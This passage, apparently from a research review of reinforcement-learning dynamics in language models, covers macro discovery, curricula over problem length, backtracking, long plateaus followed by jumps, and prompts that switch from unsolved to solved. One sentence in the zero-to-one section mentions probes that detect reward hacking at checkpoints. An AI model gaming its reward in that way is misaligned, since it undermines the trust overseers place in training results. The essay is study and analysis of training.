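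Judging from the published results, the late rise of macros passes both tests. The pretrained model solved none of the 16 problems at difficulty 5 in 16,384 attempts, so its average success rate on them was probably below 0.02%. An average rise in log-odds of 0.0007 per iteration would raise a rate of 0.02% to 50% in 12,500 iterations. A bend is also expected, because a macro helps only if the model gets the remaining contractions right, and RL improved single contractions first.

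These failures are also weak evidence of how rare the macros were. Suppose a solution at difficulty 5 needs four macros and the model uses each one 2% of the time. The model then succeeds about once in six million attempts, even though single macros are easy to find. If selection raises the frequency of each macro to 80%, the model succeeds 41% of the time. Problems at difficulty 2, which may need only one macro, can start this process.

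The timing of discovery is harder to explain by selection alone. If the probabilities of undiscovered macros stayed constant, the model would find the common ones first, and the number of new ones per checkpoint would fall from the start. Instead, that number rose until about iteration 10,000. An undiscovered macro has not earned any reward, so training on other responses must have made it more likely. This argument is weaker if some macros earned rewards in training before they first appeared at a checkpoint, which may have happened. The replicator equation does not include this effect of training on other responses, although SimHack's weights between prompts represent something similar.

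### Shortcuts in a pretrained language model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which are sequences of logical operations such as AND and XOR. They replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to eliminate one operation at a time. They then ran GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. The model again needed macros to simplify harder circuits within the limit.

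The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that needed no macros, but rarely solved harder ones even with 1,024 attempts. Each of the four harder levels had 40 circuits, and after GRPO the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Every solution to a harder circuit contained at least one valid macro.

| Macro (⊕ is XOR, ∨ is OR, ∧ is AND, ¬ is NOT) | Needed during RL | Correct uses after RL |
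|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three macros all remove a part of the circuit that always has the same value. The model evidently learned this general operation, because it could use the third macro although no training problem required it. It never used the fourth, which relies on a different principle. This pattern fits the idea that training selected a general habit better than the idea that it selected individual rewrites. However, the third macro could still have earned a reward whenever it occurred in training. Counting its uses in the training rollouts would show whether it spread without reward.

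### From easy problems to hard ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when RL progresses smoothly from easy to hard problems. In its theory, a one-layer transformer has to apply L operations from the prompt in the right order. The model can already apply a single operation almost perfectly. RL trains only the attention layer, which must find the right operation at each step. The model earns a reward of 1 if the final result is correct.

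Let Δ be the probability of the correct next result minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate on a problem of length L is about Δ^L, and the learning signal is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

This has the same form as the signal for the ten-step solution. It is tiny both when the steps are unreliable and when they are nearly perfect. Huang and colleagues prove that the model can learn short problems from the final reward alone. Beyond a certain length, the initial signal becomes exponentially small, a limit that supervised training on every step doesn't have.

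Training on a mixture of problem lengths can overcome this difficulty because the model uses the same attention weights for every length. If each length is R times the previous one and R is moderate, the model starts to improve on the next length while it is still learning the current one. The researchers call this smooth progression a relay. If R is very large, the model nearly perfects the shorter problems long before it gets a useful signal from the longer ones. Its success rate on the longer problems then stays below 1% for a long time before rising quickly to 99%.

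The delay occurs because attention has more operations to choose from in a longer problem. If attention places half its weight on the right operation among 45, the same scores would place 76% there among 15 and 92% among 5. By the time the model begins to make progress at length 45, it makes so few mistakes at length 5 that short problems provide little further signal. Problems of length 15 can help the model progress from length 5 to length 45.

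In a small synthetic experiment, a mixture of lengths 5, 15 and 45 produced the predicted relay. With lengths 5 and 35, success at length 35 stayed near zero until training ended. This confirms the plateau but not the jump that should follow it.

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO to multiply two N-digit numbers. When they trained the smaller model only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, its accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps and also improved on nearby lengths. Its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when they trained it only on five-digit numbers.

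They then compared mixtures with small and large gaps between lengths.

| Model | Small gaps | Large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

With small gaps, the model learned one length after another and made some progress even on the longest. With large gaps, learning stalled for a long time at the next length, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. The comparison is fairer for the smaller model because both of its mixtures end at nine digits, while the larger model's second mixture also contains much harder problems. Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding for these tests, which can turn a gradual change in probabilities into a jump in accuracy.

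Selection among steps can explain these results, but a separate replicator equation for each prompt can't. The success rate on long problems depends on which shorter problems are in the training data, even though the reward gap between correct and wrong answers is always 1. A correct step earns a reward more often as the other steps improve, and training on shorter problems can improve the same steps.

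The theory covers only problems that differ in length. Huang and colleagues note that hard problems may also require rare skills or involve unfamiliar subjects, and shorter problems might not help with those.

### Learning to backtrack

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) gives a theory of how backtracking can become more common. It represents reasoning as a search through a graph with several branches, only one of which leads to the target. At each step, the policy depends only on the last move. Reaching the target earns a reward, and every step reduces it.

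Shortest paths contain no dead ends, so supervised fine-tuning on them teaches the policy to keep moving forward but not to leave a wrong branch. RL teaches the policy to leave, because it gets stuck in wrong branches during its own attempts. In the theory, average search time grows exponentially with branch length after fine-tuning but only linearly after RL.

In the experiment, each branch has 15 segments. To leave a wrong branch without turning around, the policy has to make two kinds of backward move in each segment. It initially makes one of them 83% of the time and the other 17%, so it backs all the way out this way about once in seven trillion attempts. RL raises both probabilities to nearly 100%, which makes the full retreat almost certain. A search of the starting model's responses would almost certainly not find this strategy, although both moves are common from the beginning.

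In the middle of a branch, the probability of continuing backward can fall briefly before it rises. Early in training, a policy moving backward there may have turned around by mistake on the correct branch, in which case it should turn around again. As the policy gets better at moving forward, these mistakes disappear. A backward move then usually means that the policy is returning from a dead end, so continuing backward has an above-average reward. A log-odds curve would show a lasting bend, but the change in the reward gap explains it.

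The theory doesn't predict how long a rare behavior takes to spread under GRPO. Wei and Kim use only the sign of each gradient, so every logit changes at the same speed no matter how rarely the policy makes the corresponding move.

### Long plateaus followed by jumps

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports RL runs in which a language model's reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The paper calls this *grokking*, a term that originally described networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to generalize. The runs are closer to what *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* calls abrupt learning, because the model performs poorly even on the training problems until the jump.

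Their main experiment uses puzzles based on the computer game Manufactoria, in which the model writes a program that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language and the puzzles, so neither could have been in the pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, the program has to detect a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of these puzzles and solved none. If this result covers all 100 test puzzles, the model's average success rate was probably below 0.023%.

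GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Training then switched to rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed. Partial solutions improved for about 100 steps, but complete solutions remained very rare. When training continued from the resulting model with the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose to nearly 100%.

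Learning could begin because the warm-up rewarded partial solutions, which the starting model could already produce. This made complete solutions likely enough to appear in GRPO's samples. The speed test should therefore use the frequency of complete solutions after the warm-up, not in the original model.

The later plateau is also consistent with selection. Sun and colleagues used groups of 16 rollouts. If complete solutions had a frequency of 0.1% after the warm-up, the earlier formula for finite groups predicts that they would take about 23 times as long to reach 10% as to go from 10% to 90%. A plateau of 450 steps would end in a rise of about 20 steps. If they started at 0.01%, the ratio would be about 225 and the rise would take two steps. This calculation treats the puzzles as one prompt, which is reasonable if they all need the same strategy. Measuring the frequency of complete solutions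 in a large sample from the model at the end of the warm-up would show which prediction applies.

Other experiments support this account. Reusing up to three earlier successful responses in a group made the jump come sooner, as expected if successes were too rare. Training on related puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if the puzzles had the right structure. Puzzles about matching color patterns led to success, while equally difficult ones about reading colors as numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, the success rate stayed at zero even with the warm-up.

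Sun and colleagues also found a jump without a warm-up. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using only the all-or-nothing reward. Success was near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%. The starting model could already solve some of these problems, so the curve is consistent with selection from a low initial frequency.

Training also raised the model's success rate from near zero to between 60% and 70% on some problems that combined features it had only seen separately, such as a rotating container that also moves. Success on problems that required a different idea, such as finding a perfectly repeating path, stayed near zero. The new ability seems to come from combining parts of programs that training had reinforced separately.

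### Prompts that switch from unsolved to solved

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study individual prompts that go from unsolved to solved between checkpoints. They count a prompt as solved if at least one of 64 rollouts is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 math problems for ten steps, then repeated part of the run from one checkpoint with different random samples.

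Many of these switches may be sampling noise. A prompt with a constant success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of getting no correct answers in 64 samples. It would therefore go from unsolved to solved in about 25% of comparisons between two checkpoints, and from solved to unsolved equally often. The results on the training problems look similar.

| Repeated run | Unsolved to solved | Solved to unsolved | Net gain |
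|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 116 | 4 |
| Second | 117.7 | 102.7 | 15 |

These are averages over three runs. Zhu and colleagues consider the first repetition more successful because more prompts became solved, and slightly sooner, though its net gain was smaller. But on three sets of test problems, its combined net gain was larger, at 9.0 problems compared with 1.7.

They also found that failed responses had higher token entropy near the beginning if the model later solved the prompt. They interpret this as a sign that the model was close to solving it. It could also mean that the model was already solving the prompt occasionally, just as a probe for hacking may pick out checkpoints where hacking is already more common. One could distinguish between these explanations by estimating each prompt's success rate from several thousand rollouts and comparing only prompts with similar rates.

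The researchers used this signal to make GRPO learn from prompts on which every rollout fails. Their version gives the largest penalties to failed responses whose uncertainty is concentrated near the beginning. With the same number of rollouts, this raised pass@256 by 10.0 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gains amount to about three and two additional problems, respectively.
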